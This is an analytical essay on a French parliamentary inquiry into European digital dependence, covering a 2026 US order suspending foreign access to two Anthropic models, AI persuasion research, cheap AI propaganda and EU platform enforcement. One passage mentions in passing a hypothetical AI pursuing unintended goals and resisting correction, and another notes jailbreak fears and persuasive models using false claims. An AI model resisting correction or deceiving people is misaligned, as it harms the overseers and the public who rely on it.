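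The details of Khan's case are disputed. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. Either way, sanctions on one man put a whole institution's email at risk, which supports Benhamou's claim. The court has since chosen to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

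In a much larger case, on 12 June 2026, ten weeks after Benhamou testified, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models had the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic offered Fable, which had more safeguards, for general use and Mythos only to selected users. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

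The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

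The US government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to report security risks and misuse and to work with the government on future releases. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

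Benhamou commented in Atlantico on 30 June, the day the controls ended. The headline, which may be the editors' wording, is a complaint that Washington was granting permissions arbitrarily, depending on the customer. That fairly described the previous four days, when selected American organisations had regained access to Mythos but Europeans had not.

Others disagreed about whether this was a kill switch. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treated the order as the moment the threat became real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the order was probably a disputed safety measure that used the wrong legal tool, and saw no sign of a plan to cut Europe off. It pointed out that Americans had lost the models too, which was true for the first two weeks but not after 26 June.

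Both readings are partly right. The order showed that Washington can withdraw a leading AI model from Europeans overnight without consulting them, which is enough to support Benhamou's argument even though nothing suggests that Washington was targeting Europe. The practical harm was small this time because the order covered only two models and lasted 18 days.

### The American case for controls

A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. If a hostile group gets past the safeguards, the government cannot undo the damage, so American officials have a reason to act before they have proof. Export law is an obvious tool because it exists to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries. It has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains why the order applied to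 Anthropic's own staff.

Competition with China is also a factor. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass as saying the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security. *Dependance Day ?*, by France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, interprets the order as an extension of the limits on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. On this view, Washington wanted to stop Chinese developers from learning from the best American models and catching up, as DeepSeek had seemed to do.

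Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. Its main objection was that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new models.

The weakest part of the order was its use of nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out the security team of a German hospital. Chavez recommends that Washington promise its allies notice, narrower orders and continued service for essential systems. Leaders of some G7 countries reportedly made a similar request in June, asking for a way for trusted partners to regain access. Benhamou, by contrast, wants Europe to depend less on American AI.

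### Chatbots, persuasion and disinformation

The deputy Nicolas Bonnet doubted that all AI matters equally to national power. He could see how a country might fall behind in medical or military AI, but he was not convinced that winning the race for everyday chatbots would let anyone dominate the world.

Benhamou replied that large language models are tools for shaping minds. He said a recent study in *Nature* found them four times as effective as a traditional political campaign at changing opinions. He gave no title, but the study is almost certainly *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published in December 2025.

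Researchers asked about 2,300 Americans to rate the two candidates in the 2024 presidential election, then randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued for one of them. People leaning towards Trump who talked to the pro-Harris AI moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump AI moved people leaning towards Harris by only about 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

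The study supports Benhamou's concern but not his exact claim. It compared AI conversations with advertisements, but campaigns also include rallies, debates, news coverage and door-to-door canvassing. The "four times" figure comes from only one of the two American results. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, and most voters would first have to be persuaded to do that. The models persuaded people mostly with factual claims and arguments, some of them false, and used little psychological trickery. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

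Bonnet's distinction between chatbots and strategic AI is breaking down, because one model can do both jobs. Benhamou could have given a stronger answer by saying so, although the evidence came only after the hearing, when Washington treated Fable, a product for the general public, as a security risk because of what it could do with software.

He also warned that, for $400 a month, a robot can now replace a "troll farm", an office of people paid to post propaganda, and send personalised messages to millions. The figure probably comes from CounterCloud, a demonstration that an anonymous engineer built in 2023. For around $400, the system found articles online, wrote replies to them and invented journalists and commenters to spread the replies. Its creator did not release it on the open internet, so it showed that propaganda had become very cheap to write but did not test whether anyone would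 read or believe it. Operators still need an audience and accounts that platforms do not delete.

Benhamou recommends that Europe ban TikTok, and he also wants the app separated from China in both ownership and technology. He cited India, which blocked TikTok in 2020 and made the ban permanent in 2021, and the United States, which forced TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

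A change of owner at TikTok would address the risk that Beijing could influence what Europeans see, but it would do less about outsiders who exploit the app. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The suspected foreign power was Russia. Benhamou partly recognises this problem, since he also wants firmer action against American social networks and business models that depend on addiction.

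In all these examples, the danger comes from the people who own or misuse AI. In his 2026 testimony, Benhamou did not discuss whether humans could lose control of AI, for instance if a system pursued unintended goals and resisted correction. He came closest when he praised Amodei's stand on autonomous weapons, but his point there was still about ownership, that Europeans who rely on foreign tools cannot count on any ethical protection. European ownership would not solve the problem of control, because a European company could lose control of a system as easily as an American one. Another well-funded competitor might also push everyone to release models sooner. But a Europe with its own leading AI companies would have more say over how safe those models must be.

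## Why does he say regulation will fail without European companies, and what does he propose?

Benhamou argues that companies will evade European rules, or make them impossible to apply, unless Europe also has firms strong enough to compete with the American and Chinese giants. He made this argument to the 2026 inquiry, speaking as a former drafter of French, European and UN texts, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. He wants to revive industrial policy, in which the state supports chosen industries through purchasing, investment, research funding or protection. He has held this view for years, and told Annales des Mines that regulation cannot exist without a strategy (Benhamou, 2019).

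If ministries and hospitals cannot do without an American supplier, a regulator's threats against it are less credible, because pushing the supplier too hard may hurt them too. Benhamou added that fear of the kill switch makes governments even more cautious. He therefore thinks the only real sanction is a European competitor that can take customers away.

An example from his own career counts against the claim that regulation fails without European companies. In the 2019 interview he praised Jean-Michel Hubert, the French telecoms regulator with whom he had worked, for making France Télécom open its lines into people's homes to competitors. New operators such as Free grew because of that rule, so the regulation came before the companies. Benhamou can partly answer this objection, because he distinguishes "offensive" rules that help European firms grow from defensive ones that only limit the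 harm done by American firms, and he expects only the defensive ones to fail.

### Does Europe enforce its rules?

The EU's two main laws on online platforms are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets their duties, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which governs the conduct of the most powerful platforms. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the DMA up to 10%, or 20% for repeat offences. Benhamou said the heaviest of these penalties had "never" been applied.

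Benhamou's "never" is literally true but misleading, because it could suggest that no company had been fined. Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, records that the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, and X €120 million under the DSA that December. The Apple and Meta fines each came to roughly 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, so Benhamou is right that they were small. The idea that no company had been fined was closer to the truth in early 2025, when another Assemblée nationale report found investigations but no sanctions.

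He was wrong to add that no sanction had influenced how the American companies operate. In a review of April 2026, the Commission pointed out that rival app stores now run on Apple's phones and that Google no longer makes Android users sign up for Gmail. Search engines such as Qwant and Ecosia gained users once phones had to offer a choice. The Commission was judging its own work, and some results are limited. Only two messaging services, for example, have announced that they will connect with WhatsApp. Still, the search engines show that regulation and European companies depend on each other, since a choice screen needs alternatives such as Qwant, which in turn needed the screen to find customers.

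Benhamou blames weak enforcement partly on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The Irish regulator therefore handles most major data protection cases, while the Irish economy depends on these companies. Chatelain called this an untenable conflict of interest when she presented her findings, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport, à huis clos* (2026).

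Benhamou went further and said that Ireland pays the fines back because it fears the companies will leave. He gave no evidence, and the problem seems to be collection. Ireland's regulator has imposed billions of euros in fines but collected little of the money, because the companies appeal. He may have been thinking of Apple's taxes. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion from the company, and Ireland fought the order in court for eight years.

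The evidence on lobbying is stronger. Chatelain told her committee that the five largest American companies spent €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025 and had 265 meetings with the Commission, more than one every working day. That November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital law that would also loosen the GDPR. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the draft with the companies' submissions and found many close matches. Commission officials admitted to Chatelain that they had not assessed the impact of the GDPR changes. But the member states have since rejected most of these changes, so the lobbying has had less effect on the law than it had on the draft.

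Benhamou also said that former colleagues at the US State Department told him of an order to block European digital laws. This is hearsay but plausible. In August 2025 the department instructed its diplomats in Europe to campaign against the DSA. In December it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the United States. Institut Montaigne's *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made "adjusting" both laws a condition for lower steel tariffs. Ifri advises Europe to hold firm because any retreat would damage its credibility and invite more pressure.

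Brazil is a good test of Benhamou's claim because it has no technology giants of its own. In August 2024 X defied court orders to block accounts and closed its Brazilian office. A Supreme Court judge had the whole network blocked, and X gave in after 39 days and paid about €4.8 million in fines. Brazil enforced its law anyway, although Washington later cited free speech when it imposed a 50% tariff. But X was easy to replace, and many users moved to Bluesky. A judge could not so easily switch off the cloud service that runs a country's hospitals, so Benhamou's argument is much stronger for cloud computing than for social networks.

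### The New Mexico verdict

Benhamou wants Europe to regulate the business model of social networks. He asks whether a company has a "toxic" model (translated) if it depends on advertising and designs its service to be addictive so that people see more ads. European competition fines have cost the five American giants more than €17 billion since 2010, but they mostly punish companies for abusing their dominance. A company can pay the fine and keep competing for attention in the same way.

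He therefore prefers a case from New Mexico, where a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about children's safety. Meta was told to pay $375 million, less than the largest European fines. Benhamou conceded that the sum was small but called the verdict devastating as a precedent. In his view, it made Meta responsible for what its algorithm amplifies, so Meta could no longer claim that it merely hosted other people's content. He compared the case to the fight against the tobacco industry.

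He overstated the legal force of the jury's verdict. A verdict in a state trial court does not bind other courts, and Meta said it would appeal. He also told deputies that Europe had not used its own power to audit algorithms, although two months earlier the Commission had provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling and automatic playback broke the DSA.

Chatelain asked whether Europe should copy American class actions. Benhamou agreed that groups of victims should be able to sue and that the state should help them. The New Mexico case was not a class action, because the state's attorney general brought it. Chatelain's report proposes letting associations complain without naming a victim, which the GDPR already lets countries allow, though none has done so. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems told the inquiry that this would help parents who want to act against a company but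 do not want their child identified.

### The AI Act and the "third way"

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties by level of risk and bans some uses. Benhamou values its ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to rate people on their behaviour or character over time if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated part of life. Banks may still use AI to judge whether a borrower will repay.

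Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due in August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This fits Benhamou's complaint about weak political will. But the Act also covers foreign systems sold in Europe, so he exaggerates when he says Europeans who rely on them lose all ethical protection.

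Benhamou sees the ban on scoring as part of the European "third way", which he says the institute recommends in its report on AI in Europe. He now contrasts this approach with Chinese surveillance and with what he calls an illiberal American regime. In 2019 he instead described the American danger as "surveillance capitalism", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for businesses that profit from predicting and steering people's behaviour. He also said then that China gave every citizen a score that could block travel or credit. China's system is actually a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes, many aimed at companies and people who ignore court judgments, and it has never included a single national score for every citizen.

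Benhamou's third way means building products that he thinks American and Chinese companies are unlikely to build. He suggests digital health services designed around social insurance, and computing that uses less energy. In 2019 he also wanted people to have a right to disconnect any smart device, and thought privacy could become a European trademark.

Chatelain doubted the demand for European tools, because buyers had told her that American ones are familiar and work well together. Benhamou replied that AI had reached more people faster than any earlier technology, so habits can change quickly. He is right that they can, but American companies have so far benefited most from AI's rapid spread.

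### What he would do, and what it would cost

**A Buy European Act** would let public bodies prefer European suppliers, which EU procurement law now largely prevents. Public purchases equal about 15% of European GDP, a deputy told the digital minister in another Assemblée nationale hearing, so the Act could affect a lot of spending. Benhamou said that one euro of public orders is worth seven euros of subsidy to a company, but he gave no source. He also cited Draghi's figures on openness, which put trade at more than 50% of GDP in the EU, 37% in China and 27% in the United States. The figures are correct, but they count exports as well as imports, so they do not show that Europe is less protected.

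He did not estimate the cost, which would depend on whether European products are more expensive. The head of the French cloud company Scaleway told the inquiry that his company charged almost 40% less than the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, though he has an interest in saying so. The inquiry estimated that French public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on non-European software and could already replace about €1 billion of it. But European businesses spend €264 billion on American software and cloud services, so public purchasing alone will not change the market.

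The inquiry backed a Buy European Act. It also gave an example of what existing law allows. In April 2026, the Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million to four European bidders after scoring them on sovereignty. One of the winning groups includes S3NS, which runs Google's technology.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Chatelain wants its cloud standard to be as strict as France's SecNumCloud and compulsory for sensitive public uses, with a European preference for software as well. The package moves towards Benhamou's position, but governments and the Parliament still have to negotiate it.

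**Reserving purchases for small firms** would follow the US Small Business Act of 1953. American agencies must aim to spend at least 23% of their contract money with small businesses. For many smaller contracts, officials accept bids only from small firms if they expect at least two suitable ones to compete. Benhamou put the share at 27% and asked deputies to check it. His figure is above the legal target but close to what agencies actually spend. The EU has had a "Small Business Act" since 2008, but it does not reserve contracts for small firms.

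He called the measure almost free, because it redirects money that governments already spend. It could still raise prices by reducing competition. It also faces a legal obstacle, because the EU, unlike the United States, has no exemption for small-business contracts under the world trade agreement on public purchasing. In 2019 he said many lawyers thought France could adopt the measure at least for innovative products without breaking EU law.

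**Mergers** would create European companies of global scale. Benhamou complained that the Commission let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp but discouraged European technology mergers for fear of higher prices. He wants it to consider lost innovation too. Mergers would cost taxpayers nothing directly, but customers might pay more. Renaissance Numérique's *Dialogue Stratégique Franco-Britannique « Construire ensemble l’avenir de l’Europe »* (2026) proposes industrial coalitions instead of more national champions. The April cloud contracts suggest that coalitions can work, since two of the four winners were groups of companies bidding together.

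**Joint borrowing** is by far the most expensive proposal. Benhamou said the Draghi report recommends €800 billion a year for ten years, against €750 billion in total for the EU's recovery plan after Covid. Draghi did estimate that Europe needs an extra €750 to €800 billion a year, but only up to 2030. He wanted some joint debt, but expected most of the money to be private investment rather than EU borrowing. His estimate also covers energy, transport and defence, with only about €150 billion a year for digital technology.

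Even that much money might not be enough. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) welcomes protective barriers but considers the American lead so large that it "defies any attempt to catch up" (translated). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also indicated that the EU was unlikely to buy stakes in AI laboratories, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

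Benhamou argues that funding would achieve more with **fewer priorities**. He mocked an earlier French plan that supported 34 industries, saying that to choose 34 is to choose none. His own list is shorter but still broad. It covers the four sectors he named in 2022, including health and transport, plus AI, robotics, energy technology and encryption. In 2019 he suggested that a core group of countries start without waiting for all 27 EU members.

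He also wanted prizes for results instead of scattered grants, and cited an American contest for a portable medical scanner. He put the prize at $15 million, but it was $10 million. The organisers paid out only part of it because no team met every requirement.

### Would a European giant behave any better?

Chatelain agreed with Benhamou that Europe needs both strong rules and a solid digital industry, but she objected to digital giants. She told him that Google and Microsoft make money by making users dependent, raising prices and exploiting data, and that a European company could hardly match them without doing the same. She asked how large a European champion should be and how he would stop it from becoming a monopoly. As an example, she cited Total, a global French oil company over which she said the state had "absolutely no hold" (translated) while prices soared.

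Benhamou answered that Europe could contain its own giants, even if they avoided taxes or became monopolies, because no hostile government would back them. He did not say how large they should be or address the point about Total.

His reply is convincing about foreign pressure, since a French cloud company could not call on Washington to threaten tariffs or cut off a ministry. But Europe might still not restrain its own companies, because their own governments protect them too. American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015, after Germany had spent years defending its carmakers in Brussels.

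Mistral is a closer example. When its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, appeared before the inquiry, he was first asked about Mistral as an exception, because its main competitors all come from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. It is the kind of company Benhamou wants more of. Yet in 2023 Mistral lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the French government supported it. In July 2025 Mensch signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral may have had good reasons, but a leading European company with its government's support can evidently resist European rules too.

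Henri Verdier, France's former digital ambassador, told the inquiry that it is not enough to "change the nationality of the tyrant" (translated). He pointed to India, where the state requires banks to connect to a free public payment system. Hundreds of companies, including Google, compete on it, but none can shut the others out. Chatelain's report similarly favours open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, and common standards that let customers change supplier.

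The report also proposes a legal means of control, which Benhamou's reply lacks. The state would hold "golden shares" in Mistral and ChapsVision, which would let it veto the sale of strategic assets even if it owned little of either company. The shares would address Benhamou's fear that investors might move Mistral abroad, but they would give the state no say over prices or lobbying. Parliament would first have to change the law, which excludes companies founded after 2017, and the public investment bank would have to raise its stake in Mistral from 2% to 5%.
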